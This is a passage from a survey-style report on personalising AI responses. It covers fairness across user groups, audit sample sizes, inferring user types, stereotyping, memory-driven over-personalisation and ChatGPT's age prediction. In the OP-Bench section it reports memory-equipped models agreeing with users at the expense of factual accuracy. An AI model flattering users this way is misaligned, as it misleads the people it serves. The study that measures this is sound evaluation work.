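| User embeddings | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Embeddings, extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO improves on user embeddings for both groups in both datasets, which suggests that the user-embedding model was not on the Pareto frontier. PAFO's advantage over giving the minority extra weight is less certain. Personal-LLM's minority consists of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the lead of 1.7 points there amounts to five comparisons out of 300. The experiment is also a weak test of reweighting, because Zhao and colleagues tried minority weights only up to 1.3, against 1 for the majority,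 which raises the minority's share of the training objective from 15% to about 19%.

For minority users, PAFO achieves only about 30–40% of the minority specialists' accuracy gain over user embeddings. If each user's group were known, a system could use the specialist for the minority and the embedding model for everyone else, giving accuracies of 86.7% and 89.3% respectively on Personal-LLM. PAFO is therefore most useful when the developer knows the groups during training but can't rely on knowing them afterwards.

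### Overfitting the worst-off group

Worst-group training gives the most influence to the group that appears to be doing worst, and small groups are the most likely to look worst by chance. Suppose ten groups all have a true satisfaction rate of 0.65 and each supplies 25 verdicts. On average, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 0.50. A worst-group objective would then change the policy to favour a group that is no worse off than the others.

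A mistake about which style a small group prefers can spread to everyone. Suppose the majority's satisfaction is 0.70 with style A and 0.60 with style B, and a small group's is 0.50 and 0.40, so A is better for everyone. With 25 verdicts on each style from the small group, B will score higher in that group about one time in five. When that happens, maximising the worst-off group's satisfaction will usually mean giving B to everyone, because the small group appears worst off under either style. Satisfaction then falls by 0.10 in both groups. Choosing separately for each group would confine the mistake to the small group. Maximising average satisfaction would largely avoid it, because so few verdicts carry little weight in the average.

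Minimising worst-group regret can make a small group look neglected even when the shared model is exactly right for it. The method compares the policy with the best fit to each group's own data, and with few data that fit looks better than it really is. In an ordinary linear regression with 50 coefficients, a group's apparent regret is too high by half of the noise variance with 100 observations, but by only 0.5% of it with 10,000.

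A large model may also memorise a small group's few comparisons. The group's training error then falls and training then prioritises another group, even though the model may predict new comparisons from the first group no better than before.

A developer can use held-out comparisons from each group to detect memorisation and decide when to stop training. With only 25 per group, these comparisons are less useful for finding the worst-off group. Partial pooling makes extreme estimates less likely, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward estimate. Mukherjee and colleagues add a further penalty, the same for every group, for responses whose rewards are uncertain. A penalty that grew as a group's data shrank would make small groups look worse off and so give them even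 more influence.

Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis also suggests that finding the worst-off group can take a great deal of data. If the gap between that group and the next worst-off is half as large, their bound requires 16 times as many comparisons. This is probably more than is needed in practice, because confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off usually does little harm.

The most direct solution is to collect more comparisons from small groups. If a minority that makes up 20% of users supplies half of a fixed number of comparisons instead of 20%, the standard error of its estimates falls by 37%. The majority's standard error rises by 26%, which matters less because the majority started with more data. The developer can still weight the groups by their true shares when calculating the average value.

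## Can anyone check that tailoring has helped every group?

Giving a model more information about people can make it less accurate for some of them. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compares two models trained to screen 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, one with and one without age and sex as inputs. Adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The test data showed the same pattern. The increases on the training data amount to about three extra mistakes among 123 women and one or two among 49 men, so they would be hard to tell from chance.

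Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call the fair use of group information:

- Rationality: every group does at least as well with the personalised model as with a generic model trained without the group information.
- Envy-freeness: every group does at least as well with its own predictions as it would if its members claimed to belong to another group.

If both conditions hold, no group can expect to do better by withholding or misreporting its information. For a response policy, the generic model is the pooled policy. If novices get better answers when they pose as experts, the policy violates the second condition. Both conditions concern group averages, so some members of a group may still be worse off.

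### How a more accurate model can harm a group

Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example in which a model has to answer yes or no for each of 101 people.

| Group | Correct answer | Generic model's mistakes | Personalised model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | No | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | No | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | | 50 | 24 |

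The generic model cannot tell the groups apart, so it answers no for everyone. The personalised model gives each person a score, with one adjustment for being young and another for being a woman, and answers yes if the score is above zero. The score for young women therefore equals the score for young men plus the score for older women, minus the score for older men. The model is right about those three groups only if the scores for young men and older women are positive and the score for older men is negative. The score for young women must then be positive too, so the model gives them the wrong answer.

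The model halves the total number of mistakes but violates both conditions, because young women would do better with the generic model or by claiming to be older men. A separate adjustment for young women would fix this. Developers can also cause violations by choosing between models on average accuracy, which can favour a larger group and harm a smaller one.

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for violations in six clinical datasets. When they used logistic regression with a separate adjustment for each characteristic, a common way to build clinical models, four of the datasets had at least one group with a statistically significant increase in errors. They used a 10% significance threshold, which is lenient when each model has four or six groups to test.

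No fix worked in every dataset. Training a separate model for each group removed all the violations in one intensive-care dataset, but in another dataset it raised the error rate by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. In a third, adding an adjustment for each combination of age and sex removed a violation for older men but created one for older women. The most dependable fix is to give the generic model's predictions to any group that the personalised model harms, but developers first have to know which groups those are.

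### The smallest gain of any group

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain of any group:

γ = min over groups g of [error rate of the generic model in g − error rate of the personalised model in g]

If γ is negative, personalisation harms at least one group. In one of their examples, a model that used sex, race and immigration status was 0.2 percentage points more accurate overall on new data than a generic model, but less accurate for six of the eight groups. Its γ was −2.8 points.

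For response policies, γ compares the tailored policy's value with the pooled policy's value in each group. In the two-style example, the best tailored policy gains 0.15 for the minority and nothing for the majority, so γ is zero. An auditor who required a gain for every group would reject this policy, although it harms nobody. Checking whether any group loses is usually more sensible.

Either question is hard to answer when there are many groups. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether at least one group loses or every group gains at least ε. The auditor can make two mistakes: approving a model that harms a group, or rejecting one that helps everybody. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a lower bound for any possible test. With d groups of m people each, the two error rates in the worst case add up to at least

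1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

The paper applies this bound to the average of the two error rates, but that can't be right, because the formula can give values close to 100% and a coin toss has an average error rate of only 50%. It makes sense as a bound on their sum, which is 100% for a coin toss.

More groups make the test harder because there are more candidates for the harmed group and each group contains fewer people. With k yes-or-no characteristics there are 2^k groups, so each new characteristic doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. The table shows the bound for 50,000 records and a gain of 1 percentage point.

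| Characteristics | Groups | Records per group | Lower bound on the sum of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6,250 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 3,125 | 53% |
| 5 | 32 | 1,562 | 76% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48 | 97% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat a bound above 50% as too unreliable, which limits a dataset of this size to three characteristics. Even with a record for each of 8 billion people, the bound rises from 13% with 18 characteristics to 97% with 19.

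These are worst-case results, and an auditor who assumes that similar groups respond similarly needs less data. But partial pooling relies on the same assumption, so the audit could miss the small groups it needs to find, those that differ from the rest.

### Effects that real datasets are too small to test

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extend the theory to groups of unequal size and to outcomes measured on a continuous scale. They also derive a tighter bound, which applies to the average of the two error rates and never exceeds 50%. For yes-or-no outcomes and equal groups, keeping this bound at or below v requires at least

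m = ln(1 + 4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people in each group. With four groups and v at 25%, an auditor needs about 16,100 people per group to test for a gain of 1 percentage point, or 645 for a gain of 5 points. With 32 groups, the figures are about 35,000 and 1,400.

The formula assumes that exactly one of the two models is right about each person, but two versions of the same model usually agree about most people. If exactly one is right for only 10% of people, a tenth as many people are enough.

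Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to MIMIC-III, a large set of intensive-care records. They trained models to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days, with and without age and race as inputs.

| Group | Patients in the test data | Change in accuracy from using age and race |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 points |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.44 points |
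| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 points |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.16 points |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 points |

Cornelis and colleagues wanted to know whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. With these data, any test of this has an average error rate above 40% in the worst case, close to the 50% of a coin toss. The apparent loss among younger non-white patients is based on 15 people. Cornelis and colleagues suggest that a hospital would probably keep the generic model, which seems right because the average gain is small and the possible harm is larger.

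When the models predicted length of stay in days, every group appeared to gain. The smallest gain was 0.0021 on the study's scale, just above the chosen threshold of 0.002. The bound on the error rate was below 5%, and Cornelis and colleagues accepted the result. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a low bound means only that the theory doesn't rule out an accurate test, and their decision rule makes no allowance for chance when an estimate barely passes the threshold.

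### Could the tailoring be an accident?

A system that learns while it operates can seem to have found what suits each user when it has only reacted to noise. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Did we personalize?*, using HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app for 91 people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion to be active. It was more likely to send one when it predicted that doing so would increase the user's walking, but the decision was always partly random.

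For some users, the algorithm predicted a benefit from suggestions almost every day. For others, its predictions depended on the situation, such as whether the user's step count at that time of day had varied a lot over the past week. The test checks whether such patterns could have arisen if there were nothing to learn:

1. Give each user a score, such as the share of days on which the algorithm predicted a benefit. Count the pattern as striking if the score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
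2. Fit a model of the user's step counts, then set the effect of suggestions in that model to zero.
3. Run the algorithm again from the start on this simulated user. Keep the real user's situations and the unexplained variation in their steps, but let the algorithm make new random choices.
4. Repeat this 500 times and see how often the simulated scores are at least as extreme as the real one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned to use a given feature of the situation by removing only the part of the effect that depended on that feature.

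Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 had striking scores for a consistent benefit or its absence. About 20% of the simulated trials produced at least as many, so chance could explain the total. But 17 of the 18 were predicted to benefit consistently, more than in any simulated trial. Thirteen of the 18 also had individual scores that were unlikely to be due to chance.

This result supports sending suggestions, but not necessarily tailoring them, because a message that nearly always helps could go to everyone. The evidence about particular situations is more relevant to tailoring. Predictions depended consistently on step variation for 39 of 60 users and on location for 7 of 12. Both counts were higher than in any simulated trial. Predictions depended consistently on app engagement, which the designers had expected to matter, for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance typically produced.

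The test can show that an algorithm has probably learned something real about its users. The test doesn't measure how many extra steps they took because of the tailoring, so it can't replace a comparison with a pooled policy.

Language models need similar checks. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. They measured how much the model's accuracy fell for each user when they replaced that history with a random other user's. A tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect, but this could be due to chance, because there were only about five test articles per user. When the researchers simulated the same effect for everyone, an index of concentration was 0.758, almost the same as the 0.761 in the real data.

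*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) uses a simpler check for a system that adapts to the kinds of toxic language each user minds most. The check randomly shuffles the profiles among users and compares how well the system's changes match the real and shuffled profiles. If the real profiles match no better, the system has probably just made its language milder for everyone.

### Accurate reward models can leave behaviour unchanged

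Most of the experiments described earlier on sharing data and serving minorities measured how well a reward model predicts users' choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether better predictions lead to better responses. They guided a language model's writing by adding a reward model's score to the language model's own score for each possible next token. This avoids training a separate policy for every user.

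The first test measured how often the combined score favoured the responses that users had preferred. On Reddit summaries, this accuracy was only weakly related to the accuracy of the reward model alone, with a Kendall rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.31. Of two methods picked at random, the one with the more accurate reward model also has the more accurate combined score only about 54–66% of the time.

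They then compared the generated text with what users had written. The task was to write a title for a researcher's abstract, and they measured the generated title's word overlap with the researcher's own. The table gives some results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Word overlap with the real title | Wins against unguided text, judged by the method's own reward model |
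|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Personalised reward model (LoRE) | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| Personalised reward model (PReF) | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 | – |
| No reward model, but relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

A reward model that was right 85% of the time led to almost the same text as one that was hardly better than guessing. The last column shows the danger of using a reward model to evaluate text it helped produce. Nearly every title scored higher under the pooled reward model, but overlap with the real titles rose by only half a point.

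The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about personalisation. First, the rejected title in each training pair belonged to a different paper on a similar topic, so a reward model could often choose correctly by checking which title fitted the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher's taste. That would explain why the pooled model was so accurate. Second, these three reward models barely changed the text, so differences in their accuracy could have little effect. Training a policy on the rewards might change the text more, but Rezk and colleagues did not test this because they consider it too expensive to do for each user.

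A better benchmark may help a little. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs of good responses that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's stated needs. They ranked six reward models on these pairs, then ranked them again by the quality of the responses obtained with each model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and 0.37 when they trained a policy on its scores. Older benchmarks reached at most 0.14. With six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these is, although the paper calls its benchmark a robust and accurate proxy. An auditor therefore still has to examine the responses themselves.

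### What a credible audit needs

The first requirement is a good pooled policy to compare with. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) considers a system that sends each prompt to one of ten language models. Choosing the model by both the prompt and the user's tastes beats always using the best single model 65% of the time. But choosing by the prompt alone beats it 54% of the time, so a comparison with the single model would attribute to tailoring some of the gain that a pooled policy can achieve. The study scores these policies with an estimate of users' preferences, so the exact percentages depend on that estimate.

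Romanova and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter even for one system.

| What the researchers compared the user's own history with | Apparent gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 points |
| The same model with the history hidden | 4.8 points |
| A similar user's history | 3.6 points |
| A separate model trained without histories | 2.3 points |
| A synthetic history with the same article categories | 0.9 points |

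The separate model is the fairest pooled comparison, because a model that has learned to rely on the history is at a disadvantage when the history is hidden. The last row suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing which topics a user reads about rather than anything more personal.

The comparison should also run over the same period as the tailored policy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Without the unpersonalised group, the researchers could have mistaken these changes for effects of tailoring.

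Auditors also need to test the system on users who were not in its training data. In Romanova and colleagues' study, using a person's own history worked better than using a similar user's history by 3.2 points for people in the training data. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Testing on new conversations from people in the training data would have missed this drop, just as testing on new patients from the same schizophrenia trial missed part of the prediction models' failure.

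The effect of tailoring may also differ greatly between groups. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), responses based on a user profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for users who say little. Yet auditors can't check every possible group. To claim that all groups gain, they must show a gain in each one. If 20 groups all gain, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting each gain, the chance of detecting all 20 is about 1%. As in medical trials, auditors should therefore name a few important groups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

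Each named group needs its own estimate and confidence interval. Ruiz (2024), in *Sample Size Planning for Conditional Counterfactual Mean Estimation*, calculates how many people auditors need for all the intervals to hold at once. Suppose they want to estimate the satisfaction rate under each of two policies to within 5 percentage points in every group, with 95% confidence overall. Four groups require about 740 people per group and policy, or 6,000 in total. Twenty groups require about 1,040, or 41,500 in total. Even then, the estimated difference between the policies could be off by up to 10 points.

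Finally, auditors should report the smallest effect they could have detected in each group. With satisfaction rates near 50% and the usual 80% power, an audit can detect a difference of about 2 percentage points with 8,000 people per policy, 7 points with 800, and 22 points with 80. If a group had 80 people per policy and showed no significant loss, the auditors can't conclude that tailoring was harmless for that group. Tailoring may have made one member in ten dissatisfied, and the audit would probably have missed it.

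## What happens when the system infers the wrong user type?

So far in the two-style example, the tailored policy has always had correct information about which users belong to the minority, but a real system often has to infer this.

Suppose the system treats a share s of minority users and a share f of majority users as minority, and gives them all style B. Everyone else gets style A, as under the best pooled policy. The gain over the pooled policy is

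0.2 × 0.15 × s − 0.8 × 0.10 × f = 0.03s − 0.08f

| Minority users recognised (s) | Majority users mistaken for minority (f) | Users classified correctly | Gain over the pooled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | +0.030 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | +0.008 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | −0.003 |
| 40% | 5% | 84% | +0.008 |
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 0 |

A system that correctly identifies 80% of the users in each group loses nearly three-quarters of the possible gain, and one that correctly identifies 70% does more harm than good. Misclassifying majority users greatly reduces the gain because there are four times as many of them. A cautious system that recognises only 40% of minority users but rarely misclassifies majority users does as well as the 80% system.

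Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the gain. Treating everyone as majority is also 80% accurate, and it gains nothing.

With s at 80% and f at 20%, minority users gain 0.12 on average, while majority users lose 0.02. The policy therefore has a higher average value than a generic model, but it fails the condition that every group should do at least as well as with the generic model.

### When to act on a guess

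Let p be the probability that a particular user belongs to the minority. Compared with style A, style B gains 0.15 if they do and loses 0.10 if they don't, so B is better on average only if

0.15p − 0.10(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.4

In general, the threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what a majority user loses by wrongly getting the minority's response and G is what a minority user gains by rightly getting it.

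This rule explains the loss in the third row of the table. When s is 70% and f is 30%, only 37% of the users who get style B belong to the minority, which is below the threshold.

The smaller the minority, the stronger the evidence needed to reach the threshold, even though the threshold itself stays the same. Suppose 80% of minority users and 20% of majority users ask a follow-up question that begins with "why". If the minority makes up 20% of users, someone who asks such a question has a 50% chance of belonging to it, so the system should use style B. If the minority makes up 2% of users, the chance is only about 8%, and the system should keep using style A. To justify style B in the second case, a cue would have to be 33 times as common in the minority as in the majority.

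A system that follows the rule can't do worse than the pooled policy on average if its probabilities are accurate, but it can if it is overconfident. For example, if it assigns a 50% probability of being in the minority to users of whom only 30% are, it will give them style B and lose 0.025 per user.

Unequal harms move the threshold.

| Situation | Loss from a false alarm (L) | Gain from a correct detection (G) | Threshold |
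|---|---|---|---|
| Two-style example | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Resentment at being stereotyped doubles the loss | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Missing a minority user is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Missing a minority user is 100 times as bad | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Different kinds of tailoring require different levels of confidence in the inferred user type. A system might need strong evidence before it simplifies an explanation, but only weak evidence before it withholds dangerous advice from someone who may be a child.

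### Stereotypes as evidence

Language models infer preferences less accurately for people who don't fit a stereotype. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users who revealed their preferences mostly in passing, for example by asking for help with an email that mentioned what they like to eat. The researchers then asked a question on the user's behalf. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers were reasonable but only one suited that user, so guessing would score 25%.

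| Preference | Average accuracy of six OpenAI models |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of people like the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Belongs to someone else, and the model should not attribute it to the user | 17.5% |

The models' main difficulty was interpreting the evidence. Removing unrelated conversations cut the history by three-quarters but did not significantly improve accuracy.

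GPT-5 generated the data and helped decide which preferences were stereotypical, so a model with different stereotypes might show a smaller gap. The tested models also date from 2025, and newer ones may infer preferences better. But we would expect this pattern from a system that fills gaps in its evidence with information about the population. Such a system is more likely to choose the wrong style for an 80-year-old programmer who wants terse technical answers than for an 80-year-old who wants everything explained slowly. A single accuracy figure for older users would not show this difference.

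Some models will guess a user's demographics without any evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions without demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 nearly always gave an answer, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Most of the models that answered labelled the writer male, white, well off, urban and highly educated.

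The researchers asked the models for these guesses, so the results don't show how often the models make such assumptions in ordinary conversation. The options were also crude, with only "Black" and "White" for race. Panda and colleagues treat declining to guess as the only correct answer, and they found that instructing models to decline when unsure greatly reduced the guessing.

For a response policy, though, guessing from population shares isn't necessarily a mistake. If the only information available is that 20% of users belong to the minority, the system should assign each user a 20% probability of belonging to it and use style A. It goes wrong when it treats a weak probability as a definite label. Even if most users are highly educated, a system that treats every user as highly educated will pitch its answers too high for many people.

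### Cues that change the answer

Models may also adapt to cues without being asked to infer anything. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user's messages contained cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, teenage slang or playground games. Each conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on cues for nine demographic groups.

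Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, but cues associated with white users changed none. This is possibly because the models' default recommendations were already similar to those they would give in response to such cues.

Yan and colleagues then compared the models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) between the two conversations in each pair. For cues that strongly affected a model's recommendations, the size of the difference in activations usually predicted how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. The relationship was weak for cues that had little effect.

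The researchers could also remove the direction of this difference from the model's activations while it wrote its answer. In Qwen3-8B, this moved recommendations away from the stereotype in all six tests, by 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Removing the direction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points.

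Removing the influence of one characteristic without disturbing another was much harder. In 18 attempts on conversations that contained two kinds of cue, recommendations associated with the target group fell significantly in seven. Recommendations associated with the other group stayed the same in only three of those seven.

The study doesn't show that the models first infer the user's identity. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films related to Kwanzaa because of the topic alone, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of an inferred identity. Yan and colleagues also point out that some adaptation is useful. Removing the influence of age could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child.

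A model can recognise a user's type correctly and still use the information badly. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that accept speech. In one task, the model heard a speaker and chose between a stereotypical continuation and one that went against the stereotype, so an unbiased model would choose each half of the time. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88% of elderly speakers from their voices, yet it chose the stereotypical continuation only 53% of the time. When the researchers also stated the speaker's age in writing, it chose that continuation 85% of the time, although age was irrelevant to the task.

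In another task, the models had to answer in a style suited to the speaker's age and were given descriptions of a style for children and one for adults. Hearing the speaker instead of reading a transcript mostly made the models favour the children's style, whatever the speaker's age. Accuracy rose by 61 percentage points for child speakers and fell by 47 points for adults. Testing only on children would therefore make the system appear to adapt very well.

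Ambilduke and colleagues count tailoring as appropriate only when the user requests it. This rule is clear enough for a benchmark but too strict for a product, because a child can benefit from a simpler explanation without knowing to ask for one. Their results still show that giving a model more accurate information about a user can increase both stereotyping and useful adaptation.

### Personal information in the wrong place

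A system can infer a user's type correctly and still be wrong about whether it matters for the current prompt. If both types want a plain answer to a question about train times, style B is unjustified however probable it is that the user is a particular type. Over-personalisation means using personal information where it makes the answer worse.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with four memory systems. Its 1,700 tests check for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory to a model lowered its score by 26% to 61%.

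The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column comes from a separate test of how well the system recalls and applies user information.

| Memory system | Avoiding over-personalisation, average | Avoiding irrelevant personal details | Recalling and applying user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | – |
| Simple retrieval (RAG) | 56.0 | 77.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 6.1 |
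| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 77.9 |

The comparison with a model that has no memory is somewhat unfair, because such a model can hardly bring up irrelevant details about the user. Some of the drop therefore comes from having a memory at all. MemOS recalls much more than simple retrieval does, and a developer might accept some extra intrusiveness in return. In this test, Mem0 was intrusive without offering that benefit, because it recalled very little.

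The loss of accuracy is more worrying than the irrelevant details. On questions containing a factual mistake related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 for resisting the mistake without memory and between 38 and 44 with memory. This can harm any user, even one whose profile is correct.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned stored information even when nothing was relevant, and the models put more than twice as much attention on the retrieved memories as on the user's question, after adjustment for length. Filtering the memories by relevance or compressing them helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse. Relevance is also not enough, because some test questions were related to the user's interests but not about the user. For example, someone who loves hiking may ask about a trail for a friend who uses a wheelchair.

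Stored opinions can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through either memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned the economy and local matters more often for the user with typically Republican views, and democracy and global matters more often for the user with typically Democratic views. Neither user had asked for political tailoring. The study is small, and the answers vary by chance.

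### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT's system for estimating whether a user is under 18, which began to reach consumer accounts in January 2026, is a large deployed example of inferring user types. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its signals include the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain or the information is incomplete, the system defaults to the safer experience.

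This default follows from the threshold rule if exposing a child to harmful content is much worse than restricting an adult. It differs from falling back to the best pooled policy, which might well be the adult version if most users are adults.

In January, the age prediction only limited content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Since August, it has also determined who gets ChatGPT for Teens, where OpenAI has added homework reminders that suggest study mode. A wrong prediction does more harm with some of these features than with others, so they should ideally have different thresholds. A 5% chance that the user is a child may be enough to block sexual role play, while homework reminders could require a chance above 50%.

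OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The best-known figure, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, is that the system at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

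How serious a 12% error rate is depends on what the adult version allows. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, describes warnings inside OpenAI that minors could get access to a planned mode for erotic conversations, which the company had delayed by the time of the report. Such a mode would increase the harm of mistaking a minor for an adult, so the system would need to treat users as minors at a lower estimated probability that they are minors than before.

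The 12% figure also excludes adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has placed some adults in teen mode, but it's unclear how many. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week, each percentage point of error would put 9 million of them in teen mode. At a 10% error rate, teen mode would contain slightly more adults than teenagers. OpenAI could reduce the 12% by lowering the threshold for teen mode, but this would misclassify more adults.

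Adults can correct the mistake by taking a live selfie or showing government identification to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that it stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, and that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. Some of the adults in TechRadar's account still considered having to prove their age an invasion of privacy. Verification is not available to every account, although OpenAI says that adults can always verify their age if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

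An adult placed in teen mode has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old given the adult version usually doesn't. Appeals therefore leave the more dangerous error uncorrected, and OpenAI can't use the number of appeals to estimate how common that error is.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, outside testers looked for this error by registering some accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. None of these accounts switched to teen mode over many days of repeated testing, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

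The test doesn't give an error rate. The testers weren't real teenagers, so their topics and hours of use may have looked like an adult's, and the system may need more than a few days of activity. But a direct statement of age should be much stronger evidence than the time of day. Some adults will say they are 13 as a joke or in a story. Even so, if missing a child is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, a 10% chance that the statement is true is enough to act on.

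### What to do when unsure

A developer has several alternatives to acting on the most likely type. Suppose the system in the two-style example can also give a hedged answer, which starts with the direct answer and adds a few steps. This answer satisfies 66% of majority users and 60% of minority users. The table shows average satisfaction for different probabilities that the user is in the minority.

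| Probability of minority | Style A | Style B | Hedged answer | Right style, if the type were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.660 | 0.610 | 0.648 | 0.690 |
| 40% | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0.680 |
| 60% | 0.580 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.670 |
| 80% | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Falling back to the pooled policy means using style A whenever the probability is below 40%. This takes no extra work to build and limits the harm from weak guesses, but it doesn't help minority users whom the system doesn't recognise.

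The hedged answer is best when the probability is between about 29% and 55%, but only because it is better than a simple compromise. If it satisfied 65% of the majority and 57.5% of the minority, halfway between A and B for both groups, it would never beat the better of the two styles. Hedging is therefore promising when one answer can serve both types, for instance with a short summary followed by optional detail. It is less useful when the second part spoils the first, as when a student wants to solve a problem without seeing the solution.

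Asking the user is most valuable when the system is least sure what to do. Compared with choosing the better of A and B, learning the type gains 0.03 at a probability of 20%, 0.06 at 40% and 0.02 at 80%. If the question annoys users enough to lower satisfaction by 0.05, it isn't worth asking at 20% for a single conversation. If the system remembers the answer, the total gain exceeds that loss by the second conversation.

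Users' answers may also be wrong. If 10% of each group give the wrong answer, asking everyone gains 0.019 per conversation instead of 0.03, before any deduction for asking the question. That is still more than twice the gain from inferring the type with 80% accuracy.

The wording of the question also matters. A question about age or gender gives the system a label that it must translate into a style, and in the speech study such labels increased stereotyping. Asking "Do you want the answer or the steps?" is safer because it addresses the decision directly and lets the 80-year-old programmer ask for terse answers. Asking also fits what users want, as PRISM-X participants preferred systems to use stated rather than inferred information about them.

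Self-report is unreliable for age limits, though, because some children have a reason to lie. A system may therefore need to infer age to check what users say.

Letting users see and correct their profile reduces the loss from wrong guesses. If half of the majority users wrongly given style B switch back at once, the average loss from a false alarm falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the threshold for using B falls from 40% to 25%. Even the system with s at 70% and f at 30% then gains 0.009 instead of losing 0.003. The benefit is smaller if correcting the mistake takes effort, so a button beside the answer is better than a page deep in the settings.

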